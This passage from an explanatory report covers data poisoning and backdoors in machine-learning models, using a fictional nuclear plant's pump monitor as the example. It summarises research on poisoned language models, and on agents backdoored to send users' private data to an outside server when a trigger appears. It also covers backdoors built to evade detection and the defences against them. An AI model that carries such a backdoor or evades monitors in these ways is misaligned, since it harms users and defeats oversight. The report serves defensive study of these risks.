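A backdoor makes a model produce an error whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. Cinà and colleagues describe an experiment in which a yellow sticker made a classifier mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. For a pump monitor, the trigger would be a pattern in the live readings. Unless that pattern occurs naturally, the attacker needs access to the plant's sensors or network as well as the training data, so ordinary protection of live readings also helps against backdoors.

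A good score on ordinary test data is evidence only that the model's general performance hasn't been degraded. A model with a single error chosen by an attacker, or with a planted trigger, would score nearly the same as an untampered one.

### Where the pump data comes from

The pretrained model's developer gathered sensor readings from many industries. Anyone who contributed to, copied, cleaned or hosted those datasets could have altered them. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), a paper on backdoors in forecasting models, assumes that an organisation trains its own private model on public or outside data that somebody has already poisoned. *BadTime* (2025) cites earlier research in which backdoors in pretrained time-series models carried over to later tasks. El-Khatib and Madani (2026), in *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI*, a paper on networked sensors and AI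 in the nuclear industry, argue that fine-tuning is unlikely to erase such a backdoor because it adjusts the weights without retraining the whole network.

The best evidence a buyer can hope for about a pretrained model's training data is a description of the sources and a hash from the original publisher. The fictional plant has neither, because its vendor doesn't know what data the model was trained on. The pump records from other plants are somewhat easier to check, because those plants' operators can supply calibration records and a signed statement of how they collected the readings.

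The parts list left out another source of training data, a pump simulator. The vendor discloses it when the plant asks how the monitor can recognise faults that none of these pumps ever had. CISA and its partners note that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in industrial data, but also warn against depending on synthetic data. Anyone who wrote the simulator, chose its settings or handled its output could falsify the data.

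A great advantage of simulator data as evidence is that someone else can reproduce it. If the vendor hands over the simulator version, the settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the program's "random" choices), an independent engineer can rerun the simulation and should get the same file. A mismatch would show that somebody had changed the output. However, rerunning the simulation would not test whether the simulator is right about how a pump fails, and there are no real readings to compare it with if nobody has recorded that fault.

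Sensor technicians, historian administrators, whoever exported the file, or an intruder on the network between the sensors and the historian could have altered the plant's own five years of history. The maintenance records matter as much as the readings because they determine which periods count as healthy. El-Khatib and Madani warn that manipulated logs or maintenance data from a vendor could teach a predictive model to treat early signs of a fault as harmless.

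Data from the plant itself has the best evidence to check it against, because the plant still has the pumps, most of the sensors and the paperwork. If technicians opened a pump in March and found a badly worn bearing, the February readings did not come from a healthy pump, even if they are labeled "healthy".

### Experiments on industrial detectors

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) describes the first poisoning attacks on the kind of neural detector that plants keep retraining on live sensor data to counter model drift. The detector was an autoencoder, which compresses a set of readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It learns to reconstruct normal readings well, so a large gap between the reconstruction and the real readings raises an alarm.

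The data came from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, which recorded 51 sensor and equipment values every second over seven days of normal running and four days under attack. The team chose seven attacks that falsified a tank's water level. They assumed the attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector. Only readings that raised no alarm went into retraining, so the attacker had to gradually shift what the detector classified as normal.

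The researchers tried two methods on each of the seven attacks, with detectors that looked at 2, 10, 20 or 30 time steps. The simpler method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and the more elaborate one in 20. Successful attempts on the water data required between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences. Both methods failed on one attack, a slow false fall in the water level, except with the shortest window. In tests on artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data, which would take a long time to feed in and give staff more chances to notice.

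Some simple defences made poisoning harder. A stricter alarm threshold and a longer window both helped, and the longer window reduced accuracy only slightly. Pairing two detectors with different windows helped more. On artificial signals, one large falsification required 8 poisoned sequences against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone, and 62 against the pair.

Kravchik and colleagues simulated the chosen attacks in recorded data, not on a running plant, and gave their attacker more knowledge than most real ones would have. Their result still matters for the fictional plant. Its monitor doesn't learn continuously, but the vendor may use fresh plant readings for each six-monthly update. Gradually falsified readings could enter the model that way, so somebody has to approve each retraining.

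Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, later studied detectors trained on stored records. They used data from the same water plant to train 11 kinds of detector on what was supposed to be normal operation, then contaminated the training data by 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent. In some runs they included readings from real attack periods, as could happen through a missing label or a badly merged export. In others they added modest random noise to normal readings, to imitate a compromised historian or a processing fault.

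The attack readings harmed the detectors far more than the noise did. Detectors that judge a reading by its distance from its neighbours were affected most, probably because an attack reading in the training data gives later attacks a neighbour that the detector treats as normal. Several simpler statistical methods stayed fairly stable, and the neural networks fell in between. A detector's accuracy on clean data did not predict how well it withstood contamination, so a buyer can't rely on a vendor's accuracy figures instead of asking about contamination.

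Ozbek and colleagues did not optimise their false records to do the most harm, and tested only one strength of noise. They also kept the data for setting alarm thresholds clean, which they acknowledge may be optimistic, because whatever corrupted a plant's training data could have corrupted the rest of its records too. (El-Khatib and Madani are among the co-authors, so the experiment and the nuclear warning are not fully independent.)

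### Small numbers and dilution

A contamination of 1 per cent would mean 26,280 false time steps in the plant's history. Research on language models suggests that much smaller shares can be enough. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from institutions including the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

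The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. A backdoored model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced nonsense. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the total. The same pattern appeared when existing models were fine-tuned, even after the clean data was increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

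Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor producing it would survive the further training that commercial models get before release. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. Their result is still evidence against the idea that a large enough dataset makes a few bad records harmless.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the trained copy answered 72 per cent of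 ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they didn't. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task (continuing a list) with the trigger (the name), so the algorithm can't tell which of them goes with the hidden behaviour, and it tends to settle on the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule that out, which leaves the name. A simple statistical model gives the share L of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger does:

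L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03 regardless of the amount.

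The same team also found the effect in a small image classifier. They trained it on handwritten digits, including 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the false label 7. The classifier then misread 9.8 per cent of other digits as 7 when they had the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, this rose to 60.5 per cent.

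Clarke and colleagues used small models and poisoned data they created themselves, and they cite earlier experiments in which clean data weakened a poison or made no difference. Adding clean data therefore doesn't reliably weaken or strengthen a poison. The pump monitor's vendor can't check each operator's records separately and assume that the mixture is safe. One operator's false records might share a peculiarity, such as unusual rounding, and training on accurate records from the other operators could lead the model to link the false labels to that peculiarity. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising features that identify a source before mixing datasets, but they have not tested this.

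### From text to sensor readings

The figure of 250 documents does not carry over to a pump monitor. The documents in that experiment were separate items averaging 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a time step is one row of numbers that closely resembles the rows before and after it. Sensor models are usually trained on overlapping windows, so one false reading appears in many training examples. Access also differs, because language models are trained largely on public web pages that strangers can edit, while a stranger would have to break in to reach a plant's historian.

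The general lesson probably carries over, so a buyer should ask how many false records there might be as well as what share of the total they make up. Researchers have planted backdoors in models that forecast sensor-like data. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against such backdoors on traffic, weather and other time series, typically with 3 per cent of time steps and 30 per cent of channels poisoned. In the plant's history, that would be 78,840 time steps and 60 of the 200 channels. An attacker might succeed with far less, but these experiments don't show how much less.

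### Six checks and what they miss

The plant can start by checking the data's provenance, meaning its documented origin and everyone who has handled it since. A useful record for a pump reading would identify the sensor, its last calibration, the software that processed the reading and the person who labelled the period healthy or worn. Few plants will have all of this for five years of data. According to El-Khatib and Madani, there is no accepted and efficient method for tracking data from networked industrial sensors, and it is often unclear who owns the data. Provenance records can help the plant decide where to look and whom to ask, but a reading can be false even if the record of its origin is accurate.

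Hashes and signatures can show that the data has not changed since a given moment. The plant hashes its export before sending it, and the vendor hashes the file it actually loads for training. If the two hashes match, nobody altered the file on the way. A signature also identifies who vouched for it. A single hash for five years of data would reveal that something changed, but not where. If the plant had hashed each day's records as they came in and kept the 1,825 hashes away from the historian, it could trace a later edit to the day. Hashes don't detect tampering that happened before they were computed, such as false readings from an altered sensor, so the plant can't add this protection retroactively.

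Access logs show who opened or changed the stored data. Cinà and colleagues recommend letting only trusted people modify or validate training data, and keeping an audit trail to identify the culprit afterwards. CISA and its partners add that plants should know how vendors access plant data, especially remotely, through the cloud or from offshore. A data historian writes most readings once and should rarely change them, so an edit to a three-year-old vibration reading deserves an explanation. The logs won't reveal that someone altered a sensor at the pump, or that an authorised person's correction was false. They may also not go back five years, and an administrator who can change the data can sometimes change the log.

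Physical laws give the plant a way to test the readings themselves. Suppose three feedwater pumps each deliver 500 kilograms of water a second into a shared pipe. Water doesn't vanish, so a meter on that pipe should read about 1,500. If every meter is accurate to 1 per cent, the errors are 5 kilograms a second for each pump and 15 for the shared pipe, and they combine to

√(5² + 5² + 5² + 15²) ≈ 17 kilograms a second

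A falsification of up to about 3.5 per cent of one pump's flow would be indistinguishable from ordinary measurement error, but a much larger one would stand out. A computer can run this check on all 2,628,000 time steps in seconds. Vibration is one of the main signs of wear, but there is no comparable law for exactly how much a bearing should vibrate.

Duplicate sensors help where the plant has them, since two thermometers on one bearing should agree. Kravchik and colleagues caution that duplicate sensors protect against faults but not targeted attacks, because they usually share a location, a level of protection and a supply chain. A technician's handheld readings are less frequent but much harder for the same attacker to falsify.

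Outlier screening flags statistically unusual time steps. It catches gross errors, such as a sensor stuck at zero, but can miss a change to a few channels among many. If the plant's 200 channels varied independently, and each reading were expressed in standard deviations from its average, the squares of the readings at a typical time step would add up to about 200. Shifting four channels by three standard deviations each would raise that total to about 236. Around 4 per cent of untouched time steps, more than 100,000, would score at least that high by chance. Real channels move together, which changes these numbers, but normal variation in the other channels still dilutes the effect of changing a few.

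Nguyen and colleagues observed this in practice. They scored defences on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no net benefit. On traffic data, methods that filter out whole suspicious samples averaged about 0.51. Their own method, which judges each channel separately during training, scored above 0.8. The vendor would have to apply this method, since the plant doesn't do the training. An attacker can also design false data to pass screening. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) examines attacks that alter sensor data during collection and are meant to escape detection. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data for language models can also pass screening.

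Deleting outliers can also remove real faults, because faults are outliers too. A vendor who removed every odd reading from the pump records would remove most of the data on worn bearings, and the monitor would get worse at detecting faults. Someone who knows pumps has to review the readings the screen flags before anyone deletes them.

Finally, the plant can hold back a clean reference set. It might choose two weeks (20,160 time steps) during which technicians checked the important sensors against portable instruments, and store those readings where the vendor can't access them. If the finished monitor does much worse on these readings than on the vendor's test data, something is wrong with one of the two datasets. The reference set can't just be another extract from the historian, because anything that corrupted the history might have corrupted the extract too.

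A trusted reference set could also help to repair a poisoned model. The partly effective defences that Nguyen and colleagues tested, such as fine-tuning the model again, needed a clean subset of data. The plant should divide the reference set and keep one part secret, because data the vendor has trained on no longer works as an independent test. Two quiet weeks of data will contain few faults and probably no trigger, so a monitor with a backdoor could still pass this test, and finding the backdoor in a finished model takes other methods.

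### How many time steps to audit

Some falsifications only a person would recognise, such as a label that contradicts a repair report. To look for these, the plant has auditors read a random sample of its 2,628,000 time steps. If someone altered k of the N time steps and auditors examine n of them, each altered step has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. The probability that the sample contains at least one is approximately

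P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

Suppose someone altered 300 time steps, about 0.01 per cent of the history. The second column of the table is for an auditor who recognises every altered step on sight, and the third is for an auditor who recognises one in ten. The last column gives the working time at one minute per step, which is quick for checking 200 readings and the related paperwork.

| Time steps audited | Chance of finding one, if always recognisable | Chance if recognised one time in ten | Working time |
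|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 1% | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 68% | 11% | 167 hours |
| 26,000 | 95% | 26% | 433 hours |

Auditing 1,000 time steps is still worthwhile because it works well against larger contamination. If 1 per cent of the history were false, as in the mildest case that Ozbek and colleagues tested, the sample would contain ten false time steps on average and almost certainly at least one.

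The plant can improve its odds of finding the false records if it suspects that they are consecutive, as they might be if somebody falsified one afternoon's readings for 300 minutes, or five hours. Examining every 300th time step, 8,760 in all, is then certain to include one of them, whereas a random sample of 10,000 would miss them all about a third of the time. The auditor should pick the starting point at random and keep it secret. If the altered readings look like those of a healthy pump, though, the auditor could examine all 2,628,000 time steps and find nothing.

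## Testing a model whose workings cannot be read

Once the vendor delivers the pump monitor, the plant can test the model instead of relying on records of how the vendor made it. To test a conventional pump alarm, the plant would follow a routine that nuclear engineers know well.

### What ordinary verification covers

Engineers begin by numbering the requirements, for example that the alarm must sound within two seconds of a bearing passing 95 degrees. They trace each requirement to a part of the design, then to lines of code and to the tests that run those lines. They also trace each line back to a requirement, and a programmer has to justify or remove any line that serves none. Reviewers who didn't write the program read it, and testers measure how many of its branches their tests have run. A careful reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing an instruction to ignore one pump every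 March, because no requirement calls for it.

| Step | Conventional pump alarm | Neural network in the pump monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Write requirements | An exact threshold and response time | A target, such as detecting 95 per cent of worn bearings, because nobody can list every form of wear |
| Trace requirements to code | Every line serves a known requirement | No requirement corresponds to a particular weight |
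| Review the code | Reviewers can read every line | Reviewers can read the program that runs the model, but can't deduce the model's behaviour from its weights |
| Measure test coverage | Tests can run every branch | A single test may use nearly all the weights, so full coverage means little |
| Test the finished system | Confirms what the review found | Has to provide most of the evidence |
| Assess an update | Reviewers compare the old and new lines | Retraining may change every weight |

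Most of the monitor is ordinary software that fetches readings from the historian, passes them to the model and displays alerts. The plant can verify all of this in the usual way. Only the file of weights is difficult to verify, but it determines whether the monitor raises an alert.

### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

A vendor may respond to doubts about the weights by calling the model explainable. People use "explainable", "transparent" and "interpretable" loosely, but the differences between them matter to a buyer worried about tampering.

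Transparency means that the developer discloses how it made the system, including the data, the base model and the test results. This helps an investigator work out who could have interfered, but it depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge. Interpretability means that a person can follow how the model gets from its inputs to its output, as with the three-weight bearing formula. Explainability usually means that some method can give reasons for a particular output afterwards, typically by estimating how much each input contributed. (Some writers swap the last two definitions, so it is worth asking vendors what they mean.)

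Interpretability helps most directly with detecting tampering, because an engineer can notice a term that does not belong in the formula. An accurate explanation of an ordinary alert may reveal nothing about a backdoor, because the backdoor plays no part in that alert. An explanation could help once someone suspects a particular event, for example by showing that the monitor's failure to raise an alert about a pump depended on an odd pattern in an unrelated flow meter.

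### A model that passes its tests

Training spreads the association between a backdoor's trigger and its false output across many of the model's weights, so there is no "if" statement for a reviewer to find. The stop-sign experiment described earlier comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which began much of the research on backdoors in neural networks.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested how well a model with a backdoor can avoid detection. They planted backdoors in AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by using software tools or browsing the web. They did this by fine-tuning the agents on records of completed tasks, some of which they had altered. When an agent encountered a particular harmless-looking piece of text, it would send the user's private information to an outside server.

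For the tool-using agent, 40 poisoned records among about 4,000 had no effect, and 80 made the attack work about 1 per cent of the time. With 100 records, or 2.5 per cent of the data, it worked 97.1 per cent of the time. For the web agent, the attack worked 99.1 per cent of the time with 454 poisoned records, or 1 per cent of the data. The compromised agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so monitoring task success alone would not have revealed the attack.

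Some kinds of harm were easier to hide than others. An agent can leak data and still finish its work, but task success fell to 5 per cent when the researchers instead trained agents to visit an attacker's website. A pump monitor that ignored one worn bearing would be more like the agent that leaks data, because its other alerts would continue as usual.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether further training on clean data would remove a backdoor. They started with tool-using agents whose training data was 50 per cent poisoned and web agents whose training data was 25 per cent poisoned. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90 per cent of the time in the tool-using agents and every time in the web agents. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks barely changed the attack's success rate, probably because an agent could leak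 the data and still earn the reward.

These starting models were far more heavily poisoned than an attacker would need, and a backdoor planted with less poisoning might fade sooner. The agents were also language models, so their percentages don't carry over to models that monitor pumps. Still, the fictional vendor shouldn't claim that fine-tuning on the plant's own history has removed any backdoor from the pretrained model unless it has evidence from that model.

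### What 3,000 successful tests prove

Suppose the plant gives the monitor 3,000 test cases and it gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, testers set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1 per cent

The plant can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. To bring the limit down to 0.01 per cent, it would need 30,000 tests without a failure.

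This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the inputs the monitor will receive in use. Readings from 3,000 consecutive minutes would cover only 50 hours. The pumps might hardly change in that time, so the readings would count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing cases from different seasons, loads and pumps.

They can't fix the other assumption in the same way, because an attacker chooses when the trigger appears. Imagine a trigger that requires four of the 200 channels each to fall in a narrow band containing 1 per cent of that channel's readings. If the channels varied independently, this would happen by chance in

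0.01⁴ = 1 in 100 million time steps

A random sample of 3,000 time steps would have a 0.003 per cent chance of including the trigger. Even the plant's whole five-year history of 2,628,000 steps would have only a 2.6 per cent chance. The monitor would easily meet the 0.1 per cent limit on ordinary inputs but fail every time someone fed it the trigger. An attacker could also choose a combination that never occurs in normal running, such as a high motor load with almost no flow, which ordinary tests would never include.

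This arithmetic is somewhat reassuring for a plant that protects its live readings well. At one reading a minute, a pattern with a chance of 1 in 100 million would appear naturally about once in 190 years. An attacker who couldn't falsify readings would need a more common trigger, perhaps one that appears once a year, and the five-year history would probably contain several examples. Replaying that history might still miss the backdoor if the pumps were healthy at those moments, since there would have been no wear for the monitor to report. Testers can solve this by adding simulated wear to the readings throughout the history and checking that the monitor detects it each time. The test depends on how realistic the simulated wear is, but it covers every recorded combination of conditions with little effort.

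### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that even better tests have limits. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can plant a backdoor that lets it reverse any decision by slightly altering the application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

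"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives its most general proof for a tester who can submit inputs and see outputs but can't examine the model's internals. The method works on any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. The tester would in effect have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible for good signature schemes, and the proof depends on that assumption.

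The general proof doesn't cover a buyer who has the weights and can therefore do more than submit inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of model. Even someone with the weights and the training data can't feasibly distinguish the backdoored version of these models from a clean one. One kind, called random Fourier features, applies randomly chosen wave-shaped functions to the inputs and fits a simple model to the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including some about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

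The pump monitor is a deep network whose layers the vendor has trained, so the stronger proofs don't apply to it. They also show what a skilled attacker could do rather than what a typical attacker does. Even so, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume some risk of a backdoor. A plant can't accept a clean scan as proof that the model is safe.

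The researchers also considered ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. A buyer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the vendor ran the agreed training correctly. This suits a vendor that provides only computing power, but the fictional vendor also chose the model and the method. A few more rounds of training might not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive them. Adding random noise to the inputs can disrupt a trigger if the buyer knows roughly how large the trigger is. This might suit sensor readings, because noise smaller than a meter's normal error should do little harm. However, an attacker who knew about the noise could choose a larger trigger.

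*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) partly answers the theorem. If an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned data, the training procedure must learn to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. Secret keys don't help the attacker in this case. Experiments on four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, supported the argument.

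The defender still needs examples of the trigger, and a plant testing a new monitor has none. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover an attacker who alters the weights or the random numbers, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues. The proof could be more useful after an attack, when investigators at several plants might pool readings from when their monitors failed.

### Searching for a backdoor

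Ordinary backdoors may be much easier to find than the ones in the theorem. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to look for them. Its organisers gave research teams clean and backdoored models, then scored the teams' detectors on models they hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome.

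Most of the scores are AUCs. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. A buyer can't tell from the AUC how many backdoors the detector would catch at a given threshold, or how many false alarms it would raise.

**Trigger search** looks for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong output. A clean model usually needs a large change, so an unusually small one is suspicious. This was arguably the programme's most successful approach. A Purdue University team scored AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96 in rounds on images and text, and 1.00 in a round on language models. Another team scored only 0.61 in one of the image rounds, and the best trigger search listed for a round on network traffic reached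 0.71. The perfect score on language models is less impressive than it looks, because the backdoors in that round used fixed phrases. Reese and colleagues warn that triggers based on abstract ideas or the context of a conversation defeat traditional detection methods. Researchers in the programme also showed that an attacker can design a backdoor to evade some of these searches.

Microsoft has since developed a scanner for language models, which the company describes in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It makes no assumptions about what the trigger or the hidden behaviour is. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 21 per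 cent, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 tests.

The scanner relies on the model memorising poisoned training text, some of which may come out when the model generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of this idea on a backdoor triggered by a topic instead of a fixed phrase. Only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to the topic. A pump monitor doesn't generate text, so the plant couldn't use this scanner without redesigning it.

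**Weight scanning** searches a model's weights for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. One TrojAI method trained a simple classifier on the weights of models already known to be clean or backdoored. Its main version achieved AUCs of 0.89 to 1.00 in five of six rounds. In the sixth round, which covered object detection, its AUC was only 0.52, barely better than guessing. Each round's training set contained 120 to 288 models. The fictional plant has one monitor and perhaps its earlier versions, and nobody has a labelled collection of backdoored pump monitors that it could use.

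Work on language models suggests that weights can reveal much about a trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), one method recovered the trigger in all twelve cases in which attackers had tried to bury its traces deeper in the model, and a simpler method recovered it in eight. A defence must also avoid false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues tried a defence called Watch the Weights, which uses the changes made by fine-tuning to decide which activity inside the model is abnormal. It detected every attack, but it also flagged 97 per cent of harmless tool-use tasks and all the harmless web tasks, because the clean data used to calibrate it was too different from those tasks. The same problem might arise with a pump monitor after a refuelling outage changes the plant's normal readings.

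**Activation analysis** examines the intermediate numbers that a model calculates as it processes an input. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 40 language models to recognise patterns in these numbers that appear when a backdoor is active. The best classifier for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from others in two sizes of language model. In both studies, the researchers already knew the triggers and used them to find the patterns. These methods could help investigators understand a known backdoor, but they are less useful for deciding whether to accept a new model.

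**Comparison with a separately trained model** can expose behaviour that only one of them learned. In TrojAI, teams trained several "student" models to imitate a suspect one and looked for discrepancies, which were larger when the original contained a backdoor. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods for testers with little data. The plant could also compare the monitor with a model that its own engineers trained on checked readings. Even models without backdoors will sometimes give different outputs, so the engineers would have to investigate each difference, and two models trained on the same poisoned history might give the same wrong answer. Comparing outputs on ordinary test data can also miss a backdoor, because the trigger may never appear in that data.

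**Red-teaming** means asking specialists to attack the system as an adversary would. Reese and colleagues recommend it before any critical use but give no detection rate. A red team's success depends on its skill and time. For a pump monitor, the team would need people who understand pumps and could try combinations of readings that are physically possible but rare. Without that knowledge, it might spend weeks on inputs that no set of sensors could produce.

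Any of these checks may find a weakness that nobody planted. Models can learn false shortcuts from untampered data, and TrojAI's researchers call these natural trojans. A pump monitor might learn to report a pump as healthy whenever its standby pump is running, because no bearing in the training data happened to wear out at such a time. Finding this shortcut would count as a false alarm in a search for sabotage, but the plant would still want to fix it.

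False alarms matter even more if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoors but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. Among a thousand models, it would raise about 50 false alarms and probably one true alarm. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to delay installation and examine the model more closely, but would not be enough on its own to accuse a supplier.

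A plant that finds a backdoor in a model may not be able to remove it. TrojAI's methods could weaken backdoors, sometimes greatly, but Reese and colleagues say that removing them completely without harming the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem. The plant would be better off rejecting the model and asking for a replacement trained from a different base model on checked data.

### Tests on sensor models

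TrojAI covered images, text, game-playing agents and cyber security tools, but none of its tasks involved time series, the sequences of readings a pump monitor processes. Its teams also found that a detector built for one kind of model often failed on another. Nguyen and colleagues say backdoor defences for forecasting models are largely unexplored.

The closest public test of searching finished sensor models for triggers is a 2025 competition supported by the European Space Agency. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 217 teams tried to reconstruct triggers hidden in 45 models that forecast spacecraft readings. The organisers made these models by fine-tuning a clean one on poisoned data, much as a compromised update might alter the pump monitor. The contestants received the clean model and clean data, and they knew the triggers'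 length and that each backdoored model would repeat its trigger in the forecast.

Even with this help, only half the teams did better than a blank answer claiming there were no triggers. The winner's reconstructions had an average error of 0.044, compared with 0.173 for the blank answer, and most of them closely resembled the real triggers. The winning program took about 13 hours to process all 45 models. The top three teams correctly handled the one model that had no trigger, but a single clean model is far too small a sample to estimate a false-alarm rate.

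The spacecraft models used three channels, whereas the pump monitor uses 200. The plant also wouldn't know the trigger's length or its effect. Kotowski and colleagues say that the winning methods don't scale well to such cases. The plant could still try this kind of search on each update, using the previous version as the reference, but it would miss a backdoor present in both versions.

Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) had much better results in *The Target Betrays the Trigger* by searching the training data instead of the model. To teach a model a false forecast, an attacker has to put false continuations after the trigger in the training data, and these have something in common even if the attacker varies the details. Their method looks for patterns that recur more often than normal daily cycles would explain. It identified 99.8 per cent of the attacked channels in traffic, weather and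 electricity data. It also caught 351 of 352 channels attacked by an adversary who knew exactly how the method worked.

The fictional plant could screen its own history this way before sending it to the vendor. The plant doesn't have the other plants' records or the pretrained model's data, so the vendor and the model's developer would have to screen those. The method assumes that most channels haven't been tampered with, and it can't find a backdoor that someone wrote directly into the weights.

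### A simpler model

Since the plant can't rule out a backdoor in a deep network, it might ask whether it needs one. Physics provides one alternative. The useful power a pump delivers is the volume of water it moves each second multiplied by the increase in pressure, and its efficiency is that power divided by the power going in:

efficiency = (flow × pressure rise) / input power

If a feedwater pump moves 500 kilograms (about 0.56 cubic metres) of hot water a second and raises its pressure by 7 million pascals, it delivers about 3.9 megawatts to the water. If the pump draws 4.9 megawatts, its efficiency is about 80 per cent. If it later needs 5.2 megawatts for the same work, its efficiency has fallen to about 75 per cent, which warrants investigation. If each measurement is accurate to 1 per cent, the combined error is about 1.4 percentage points, so this drop of more than 4 points would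 stand out. An engineer can check the calculation in a few minutes, but the calculation wouldn't detect a bearing that had begun to vibrate without yet wasting much power.

A statistical formula can cover more sensors. Obioma and colleagues used ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while keeping the weights small, to predict each channel from the others. On clean days, the median channel's formula accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the traffic and electricity data, and more than 99 per cent in the weather data. Simple formulas can evidently predict normal readings very well when sensors move together. They did worse on a few channels, and accounted for less than half the variation in 4 of the 21 weather channels.

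Even a simple formula becomes hard to read if it is large enough. Predicting each of the plant's 200 channels from the other 199 would take about 40,000 weights, and related sensors can produce weights that look strange but are harmless. Engineers would do better to choose five or ten relevant inputs for each important reading. This would probably reduce accuracy, but they could check every weight.

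A deep network may recognise a combination of small changes across many channels that no engineer thought to put in a formula, and so give maintenance staff weeks of extra warning. A plant that rejects the network for fear of sabotage might miss more worn bearings through ordinary error than it would have missed through tampering. This is a strong argument for using the network if the conventional alarms will work regardless of what it does.

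By contrast, a small, readable model gives an attacker less room to hide a rare exception, and engineers can trace, review and test it much like ordinary software. TrojAI's researchers found that backdoors were easier to hide in oversized networks doing simple tasks. Several simpler detectors also stayed fairly stable in Ozbek and colleagues' contamination tests. Someone could still tamper with a simple model by raising its alert margin from 8 degrees to 15, but a reviewer could see the change.

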